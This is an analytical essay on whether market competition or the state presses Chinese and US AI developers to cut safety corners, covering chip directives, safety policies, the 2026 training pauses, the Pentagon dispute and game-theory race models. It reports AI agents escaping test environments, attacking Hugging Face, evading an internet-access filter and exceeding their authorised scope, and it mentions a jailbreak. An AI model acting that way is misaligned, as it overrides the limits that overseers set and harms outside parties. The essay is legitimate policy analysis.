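ByteDance and Alibaba went further than the published rules required when they shut down the AI companions on Doubao and Qwen, since adults may still use companion chatbots that have the right safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that Doubao's notice attributed the change to "product function adjustments", while Chinese state media confirmed that the shutdowns were about compliance. The notice also directed users to a separate companion app, according to The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*. ByteDance may therefore have complied in a way that served its commercial interests, protecting its main product from regulators while keeping its companion business in another app.

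Some of the duties are vague, and providers write their own assessments. But the duties are legally binding, a regulator reviews compliance, and a company that refuses to comply can lose its service. The Chinese government can evidently write a largely enforceable AI safety rule and get the biggest companies to act on it within about three months. It has not yet written one about models that deceive their testers or escape from a test environment.

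The ethics-review measures from the same spring may come closer. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten departments turned abstract ethical principles into procedural requirements that officials can check. A company whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up a committee to review it, and certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health also needs a review by experts. Because the duty depends on the activity, it could apply to research that the Interim Measures do not cover. The weakness of this system is that the company sets up the committee that reviews its own projects.

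### Directives on chips, data and travel

Beijing has put at least as much effort into deciding whose chips its developers use, which is not directly related to safety. Most of what is known about this comes from unnamed sources.

In December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The next month Chinese customs told agents that H200s could not enter the country. *ByteDance, Alibaba Get Beijing Nod to Buy Nvidia's H200 Chips*, a Reuters story published by Asia Financial, cites unnamed sources who said officials had already told companies to buy the chips only when necessary. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s, and later in January Beijing approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The sources said the terms were too restrictive for the companies to turn the approvals into purchases.

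By May the US government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any. The buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, according to a Reuters report cited in Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Beijing was blocking the purchases to protect its own chip industry, as The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips* reports. Lutnick had an interest in blaming Beijing, but a spokesperson for Nvidia, which has to keep on good terms with both governments, also complained in September about "China's own limits on US imports" and about outdated American export controls, according to *China may let ByteDance, Alibaba buy new Nvidia chips* (2026).

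Officials relented a little in July. They would let selected companies buy H200s if the companies explained why a Chinese chip would not do, according to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026). *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the total might stay below 200,000. The companies could use the chips only for training and would have to run their finished models on Chinese ones, according to *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026). All three reports rely at least partly on unnamed sources. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly received 10,000 chips each (Moon, 2026, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, citing the Financial Times).

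If these reports are right, the companies obeyed even though it left them with far fewer chips than they wanted. The two known to have received H200s had 20,000 between them, seven months after the industry had ordered over two million. The effect on safety is hard to judge. A shortage of chips slows the training of all models, including dangerous ones, but it may also tempt developers to use less of their scarce computing power for testing. As far as anyone can tell, officials intended neither effect, and a government that wanted safer models would have chosen a different policy.

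The CAC's visits to DeepSeek and Moonshot were about protecting data, and limits on travel have a similar purpose. The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information about China's progress. Such an instruction also keeps Chinese safety researchers from discussing their work with foreign colleagues, so it could unintentionally weaken safety slightly.

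### Has the state ordered haste?

None of these cases involves an official telling a developer to shorten a safety test or release a model early. Such a case would be the most useful evidence for supporters of a treaty that binds governments.

The nearest evidence is indirect. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2027, which gives developers a reason to have products ready early. The July decision on chips also encouraged speed. Analysts quoted by Feng thought it aimed to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck". But a developer could comply with either policy and still finish every test.

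There may be no documented orders to cut tests because officials don't give them, or because outsiders don't hear about them. The chip guidance suggests that informal instructions do leak, since it reached Reuters within weeks. But that guidance affected many companies, including an American supplier with reason to complain. If an official quietly told one developer to release its model before a party congress, far fewer people would know. The lack of documented orders is therefore only weak evidence against the claim that the Chinese state hurries its developers.

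The companion rules are slightly stronger evidence against the claim that the Chinese state sacrifices caution for speed. They took effect while Beijing was trying to catch up with the United States in AI, and popular products lost some features as a result. Some companies warned that rigid rules would impede innovation, according to The Straits Times, but Beijing enforced its deadline anyway. This at least rules out the simplest version of the claim, that the state always puts speed first.

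A government that can make rival companies withdraw a feature within weeks of one another could also make them rush, or make them all adopt a safety test. A treaty that stripped Beijing of its power over developers would remove the best means of enforcing it in China, so a treaty has to forbid only particular uses of that power.

### Commercial pressure

Chinese developers would have plenty of reasons to hurry even without pressure from officials. In May 2024, after DeepSeek had released an unusually cheap model, ByteDance priced its Doubao model far below most competitors. Within a week Alibaba had cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and a few hours later Baidu made two of its own free. There is no sign that officials asked for these cuts. The companies were competing for customers, and those with the thinnest margins had the least money to spare for work that customers don't see.

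Competition may also undermine the state's safety rules. The filing test has since become a national standard, with more detailed practices for cleaning training data. In a note to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the American research centre CSET doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration in the Chinese AI industry". The note gives no example of a company that ignored them, so this is an informed guess. If it is right, competition weakens the caution that the state requires, which is the pattern that advocates of global standards expect in the United States.

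Open-weight releases are also partly a commercial strategy. A Chinese developer little known abroad can win users who would never send their data to a server in China, because they can run the model themselves. A cloud company such as Alibaba can then sell computing power to some of them. If Beijing requires the most capable models to stay closed, as MacCarthy expects, it will be restricting a practice these companies chose for business reasons.

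Investors now add to the pressure. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed companies, and Moonshot has reportedly moved towards a listing in Hong Kong. Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the need for capital can speed companies up or slow them down. A company that has to show growth to get funding will release products sooner, while one that can't cover its computing costs may postpone or scale back its training. But postponing training for lack of money is different from delaying a launch to fix a fault, and a company short of money may be even more anxious to earn something from the model it already has.

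The US government also constrains these companies. In November 2026 its Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, which many had been using to train their models. Zhipu, known internationally as Z.AI, fell behind schedule on its next flagship model. Moonshot warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to the Reuters report *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). There are no reports that either company has skipped a test to make up the time, but a listed company with a late product has an obvious incentive to do so.

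The same restrictions are an unusually good test of what moves the big companies. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is now considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar changes, according to unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*. They have not settled on the amounts because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces its rules. Beijing had pressed them for a year to buy Chinese chips, yet they still planned to spend billions on American ones, and an American rule did more to change that plan than the Chinese guidance had. They obeyed Beijing when it blocked a purchase, but otherwise bought the chips they thought were better.

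### How obedient are the companies?

Private companies and academic institutes drafted all the Chinese national technical standards for AI that Zhu examined, even though the institute that runs the main standards committees belongs to the industry ministry. The state started the process, supplied resources, set limits and published the result. Zhu calls this arrangement "enterprise-led and state-guided". On this evidence, Zhu calls the common picture, in which the government commands and private companies have little option but to follow, an "oversimplification" that can mislead.

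This finding has limited bearing on safety decisions, because a company can have great influence over a standard and still be unable to refuse an order. The government also keeps control of the subjects it cares about most. For example, the standard that put core socialist values at the top of its list of risks took its requirements from the government's Interim Measures. The paper dates from August 2024, before DeepSeek's success made frontier AI a matter of national prestige, so officials may have become more involved since.

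Zhu shows that state direction and commercial interest are hard to separate in China. If companies help write a test that the state then requires, they will probably be able to pass it without losing much time. The final Interim Measures required fewer security assessments than the draft, which suits companies that want to launch quickly, though the change alone does not show who asked for it. Safety decisions might often come from both the state and companies.

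No such list exists for China, and the public cases do not support the claim that pressure against safety comes mainly from the state. They show that the government can overrule any developer. It did so on chips for industrial reasons, while its intervention on companion chatbots made companies more careful. The day-to-day reasons to launch early come from prices, investors and delayed products, much as they would elsewhere. A common standard that only protected Chinese developers from their government would therefore leave them under competitive pressure from one another.

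## US AI firms between market pressure and government orders

American developers also compete on price and speed, and the effect on safety is better documented in their case. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a safety policy under which the protection they promise can depend on what a rival does. American companies can also sue their government, so disputes that might stay private in China have ended in published judgments.

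### How the market reaches a safety decision

In the earlier example, a developer's model breaks out of a test environment three weeks before launch, and the safety staff want two more months. Suppose the model would bring in $500 million a month. If customers are willing to wait, the delay postpones $1 billion of sales. If a rival launches first and customers worth $100 million a month sign one-year contracts with it, the developer also permanently loses $1.2 billion of sales.

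Managers can estimate these losses fairly well, and their own company bears them. The harm from a faulty model is much harder to estimate and may fall mostly on outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's failed test harmed Hugging Face. A company that considers only its own interests will therefore tend to launch sooner than the public would want, even if its managers fully understand the risk.

Investors add to the pressure to move quickly, as they do in China, because developers pay for chips and data centres long before customers pay for the models. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, by Ghaffary and Eastland, reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in the funding round before it announced, on 1 June 2026, that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The company was considering a listing as early as October. Managers of a company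 preparing to list have to explain any late product to the investors deciding what its shares are worth. A listing might also make a company more careful, since shareholders can sue over risks it concealed from them.

Employees can add to commercial pressure or resist it. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The board had the legal power to overrule commercial interests, but could not use it once staff and investors opposed the board. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned, publicly complained that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety, and then joined Anthropic.

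Anthropic tries to use recruitment to make its rivals safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. Amodei claims, without naming an example, that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about what attracts staff. Amodei presents recruitment only as a counterweight to the commercial race to the bottom.

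### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer). Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy defined levels of capability and the protections that would keep the risk acceptable at each level. If Anthropic lacked those protections, it was to stop, regardless of what competitors such as OpenAI or Google were doing.

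Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, now separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but cannot promise to follow alone. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", in which companies acting alone cannot achieve what they could together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

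The new policy still includes two promises to delay, but both depend on competitors.

- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
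- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it can.

A model currently counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Neither promise covers a weaker model, even one that has escaped from a test. Neither applies if even one careless competitor is at the frontier, because Anthropic would then lack a safe lead and its rivals would not all be careful. A pause would probably matter most in that situation. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell which scenario it is in.

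This case is close to the evidence needed to support the argument for global standards. Anthropic dropped a stated safety rule and, in its own document, attributed the change to what rivals might do. *The Wall Street Journal* attributed it to competitive pressure, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls oversimplified but not wrong. However, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it weakened the pledge in anticipation. There is no evidence that it had been about to pause.

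Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a pause by one developer could leave AI development to less careful ones. But if every developer reasons this way, none will pause. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, so an outsider would find it hard to prove that the company should have stopped.

Some other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic must now publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If a report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger its rivals already create, both Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must approve it. If Anthropic significantly redacts a report on highly capable models, an outside expert must review it. These requirements make it harder for Anthropic to hide a risky decision, but they would not stop it from making one.

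In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened one interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams concentrate on frequent evaluations. The change might have been meant to improve the testing or to relieve a busy company, and Anthropic did not mention any rival in the document, so it is much weaker evidence of market pressure than the change of February 2026. The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

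### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks and what safeguards it then requires. OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements "if another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". Under its own rules, it must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

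These limits are real, but the third is weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival releases a model that can help a beginner attack a power grid. OpenAI could then argue that releasing a second model with the same ability adds little to the overall risk, because attackers can already use the first. One careless release would make the next easier to justify. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met the conditions.

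According to Fortune (2025), critics objected at the time to both the clause and OpenAI's decision to make it voluntary to test a model's ability to spread disinformation. The clause shows what OpenAI is prepared to do under pressure from a rival, but the company does not seem to have invoked it so far.

State law may not close this gap. California can fine a company that ignores its own published safety framework, but developers have written separate documents to comply with the law. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties in California and Europe. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the California law alongside its scaling policy. A company can therefore change some of its voluntary promises without changing the document that the state can enforce.

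### Shortened tests and late reports

The policies describe what companies intend to do, but there are a few reports of hurried testing. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to finish testing its GPT-4o model in about a week, to meet a launch date its leaders had chosen. Employees complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the team. It announced the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, though the timing does not prove that Google's plans determined the date.

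In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers sometimes had only days to assess OpenAI's newest models, whereas some testers of GPT-4 had six months. Its sources blamed competitive pressure. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework appeared shortly after such reports. The framework relies on automated tests, supplemented by in-depth reviews. Automation might explain some of the difference, since automated tests can be much faster than manual ones, but it is less likely to help with dangers that nobody has yet thought to test for.

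Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document describing the model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks after making the model available in March 2025. Google called the first release experimental, but the public could already use the model, and outside researchers could not examine the safety results until it was in wide use. The late publication does not mean that Google skipped any tests.

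The GPT-4o case is the strongest of these because employees linked a short test to a fixed launch date. Like the *Financial Times* report, it relies largely on unnamed sources. Neither report identifies a serious harm that longer testing would have prevented.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers also paused work for safety reasons in the summer and autumn of 2026. After finding that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training through trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations, halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*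 (2026).

OpenAI stopped training again in September after an agent in one run evaded a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run, then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), this was because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

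OpenAI lost weeks of training and a planned launch, and Anthropic lost some weeks of work, but neither seems to have published an estimate of the lost revenue. Investors do not appear alarmed. The day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors may not accept that valuation, but OpenAI probably would not seek it if it expected caution to ruin the company.

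Rival US firms did not all pause at the same time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer pauses probably overlapped, but each company was responding to its own incidents. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, between its two pauses. That month, while OpenAI was dealing with its second escape, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. According to ETV Bharat, Meta delayed a model called Muse over safety and security concerns, although Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

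No regulator is known to have ordered any of these pauses, but most followed an incident that the company could not easily ignore. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best candidate for voluntary restraint, because OpenAI's own tests found the fault before release. But OpenAI was under a Senate inquiry over Hugging Face at the time, and a scandal involving the new model would have been damaging. The pauses show that competition does not always prevail over safety, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a developer would stop because of a worrying test result if nothing had yet gone wrong in public and a rival was about to launch.

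Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when this puts it at a disadvantage, but thinks that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. In September, both companies promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. According to Mowshowitz, they have let evaluators in but have not given them all the access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

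### The Pentagon and Claude

American developers face pressure from the government as well as the market, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reports that the two sides began negotiating the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, that September, and that the talks broke down.

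Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous lethal weapons. Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough for such weapons, which makes that restriction a safety rule even under a narrow definition of safety. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use the technology it had acquired in any lawful way.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide its technology. Days later he instead declared the company a threat to the military's supply chain, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On the same day, 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s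 Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) reports that Hegseth relied on a procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, and told military contractors and suppliers to cut commercial ties with the company. The government had previously reserved the supply-chain threat label for foreign adversaries.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, saying that if the Pentagon was worried it "could just stop using Claude", as quoted in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The military was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran at the time. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and permanently blocked the designation, mainly on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. An internal Pentagon memorandum had cited Anthropic's dealings with the press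 as a reason to raise the company's risk level, and Lin concluded that the government was punishing a critic. She also found that Anthropic had received no notice of the designation or chance to contest it.

The Washington case concerned a separate designation under a different rule, and Anthropic lost. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying the question is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might stop the model from doing work the contract allowed. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it does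 not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

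The two judgments leave a developer with less protection than Anthropic's victory in California suggests. Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers, and did not give Anthropic a general right to keep the Pentagon's business while refusing its demands. Much of the ruling relied on Anthropic's public criticism, so a company that quietly refused the same demand would have a weaker free-speech claim, although it could still object to an unfair procedure. In the Washington ruling, the restriction itself was the reason for excluding the company.

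An ordinary customer who dislikes a product's restrictions can buy a different one. Hegseth went further by telling other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic, which put far more revenue at risk than the Pentagon's contract was worth. The state was in effect creating market pressure. Anthropic kept its restrictions anyway, but a smaller company that depended on defence contractors might not have survived long enough to win in court.

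### The June suspension

The government's next major intervention pushed towards more caution. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its most powerful model, Mythos 5, with extra safeguards against misuse, including for cyberattacks. Days later, on 12 June, the government sent Anthropic a letter suspending access to both models for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off access for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

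The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. A trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read software and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same. It also argued that if officials recalled every company's models over jailbreaks this narrow, all new launches of frontier models would halt. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the jailbreak, and the government never published its evidence.

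The legal basis for the order to Anthropic was export control. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. Lawfare explains that the Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is informed" letter. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China. Gold's *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (2026) notes that the order to Anthropic reportedly required a licence even for transfers within the United States.

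Lawfare considered the legal framework at least plausible on its face, but its details fitted the order badly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog reports that Commerce cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence use by people from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, whereas the order covered all foreigners except lawful US residents. Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for widely available software. Commerce withdrew the order before any court is known to have ruled on these points.

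On 26 June, officials let selected American companies and agencies resume using Mythos 5, and four days later they lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic promised to "proactively deter and address security risks" and to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland. Neither side described the technical changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 18-day suspension made Fable 5 safer. The suspension was costly for Anthropic, and critics complained that it gave Chinese developers time to catch up.

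At the government's request, but without a known formal order, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to partners the administration had approved. It warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default. The request resembled the informal guidance that Chinese regulators give. A recent executive order had asked companies to share models with advanced cyber abilities up to 30 days before giving other partners access. Sharing was voluntary, but after what had just happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion.

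The suspension also did little to reward careful testing. Anthropic had worked with the US government and others for thousands of hours to find weaknesses in Fable's safeguards before launch. It still lost its newest product over a fault that, by its account, other models on the market shared. If one company can suffer this way while its rivals keep selling, developers may become more careful, but they may also become less willing to report flaws to officials or partners.

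### Which pressure is stronger?

These cases support the claim that pressure on American firms comes chiefly from the market, but only in a limited sense. The two companies that wrote exceptions into their safety policies had rivals in mind, and the reports of shortened tests attribute them to launch dates and competition. When the Pentagon demanded weaker restrictions, Anthropic refused and accepted the loss. Competition has been more effective than the government at changing American safety rules. That may be partly because competition affects every launch, whereas the Pentagon confronted one unusually stubborn company.

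The clearest public case in either the United States or China of a government trying to make a frontier developer drop a safety restriction is the Pentagon's pressure on Anthropic over its restrictions on autonomous weapons. Secrecy may explain the absence of a Chinese equivalent, but supporters of a global standard cannot treat state pressure as only a Chinese problem. A rule that bound American companies but not the Pentagon would not have protected Anthropic's restrictions.

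## How a common rule would change competition between firms

Anthropic and OpenAI both cited their rivals as a reason to allow themselves exceptions to their safety promises. A rule that applied to every developer would remove that reason, at least in principle. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help show when such a rule would work and whether it would need penalties.

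### Two firms and one decision

Suppose two developers, A and B, have each just finished training a model. Each can spend another two months testing it fully or ship it early. The numbers in the table measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting profit, reputation and anything it values for its own sake, such as safety. The first number in each cell is A's and the second is B's.

| | B tests fully | B ships early |
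|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A ships early | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If firm B tests, firm A gets 3 by testing and 4 by shipping early, because it can win customers while B is still testing. If B ships early, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by shipping early. B faces the same payoffs, so each firm does better by shipping early, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both ship early and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both tested.

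Shipping early is worth 1 more than testing in either column, so A gains from it even if it is certain that B will keep a promise to test. Promises therefore don't solve the problem, but an expected penalty above 1 does, because it makes testing the better choice whatever the rival does. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so the penalty has to be above 2 if inspectors catch half of all violations, and above 10 if they catch one in ten.

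Once the expected penalty is high enough, both firms test, neither pays it, and each gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2. So two companies that care only about profit could sensibly ask the government to regulate them both.

Developers might also keep testing for safety without a regulator, because they face the same rivals again with every new model. Suppose each firm tests its models before release until the other cheats by shipping early, and from then on always ships early too. A firm that cheats gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so it gains nothing overall if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. But firms may still cheat if they can hide it, or if they think one round might decide the whole contest. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, could give the leading developer a reason to think one round might be decisive.

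### When assurance is enough

Now suppose that a careless launch by either firm could cause a disaster that discredits the whole industry. Joint testing becomes the best outcome for both, and a firm that ships early on its own gets a payoff of only 3.

| | B tests fully | B ships early |
|---|---|---|
| A tests fully | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A ships early | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A now prefers to test if B tests, but still prefers to ship early if B does, because testing alone would lose it customers without preventing the disaster. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will test with probability *q*, testing is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A on average, and shipping early is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*). Testing is better when *q* is above one half.

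No penalty is needed here if an inspector can show each firm that the other is probably testing. But the inspector has to be more convincing if a firm loses a lot by being the only one to test. If a lone tester's payoff were −2 instead of 1, A would have to be more than 80% sure that B was testing.

### Which game are AI developers playing?

A prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game look alike from outside, because a careful firm loses out to a careless one in both. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all labs slow down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that knew its rivals were testing would still ship early, whereas in an assurance game it would test too.

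According to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. In November, OpenAI complained in *People must remain in control of the future* that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards. Firms would say such things in an assurance game, where each prefers to slow down if the others do, but also in a prisoner's dilemma, where each wants its rivals to slow down while it carries on.

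#### The published models

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build an AI so powerful that only the first one matters. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (certain disaster) to 1 (perfectly safe). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much a team minds losing to a rival.

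When two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Overtaking is worth about *s* − *d* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore deter the follower only by keeping *s* at or below *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to 40%.

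Surprisingly, the model also finds that danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that learns a rival is close behind has to hurry. OpenAI recently decided to publish a measure of its models' progress, which it hopes will help developers agree on common limits. The model suggests that publishing such figures long before a rule exists should worry developers. It doesn't show that publication would be harmful alongside a rule, because it includes no limits or inspectors. Knowing whether a rival has finished its tests is different from knowing its capabilities, and more useful for assurance.

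Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote that companies face a collective action problem, but that five conditions make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the others will cooperate. The other four correspond to the numbers in the tables: a large benefit if everybody cooperates, a small loss from cooperating alone, a small gain from cheating while a rival cooperates, and a bad result if everybody cheats. Changing these numbers can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. For example, customers who refuse to buy untested models reduce the gain from cheating.

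In later work, the answer depends on timing and on how bad a disaster would be. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues simulated developers that copy whichever strategy does better. When a developer could win the race soon, those that ignored safety did better than those that didn't, but society was worse off. Private and public interests conflicted only under some conditions, though, and in slower races a little more risk-taking sometimes left society better off. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that if superintelligence would be powerful enough to justify a race between governments, the race would be so dangerous that both sides should prefer to cooperate if they could trust each other, a situation known as an assurance game.

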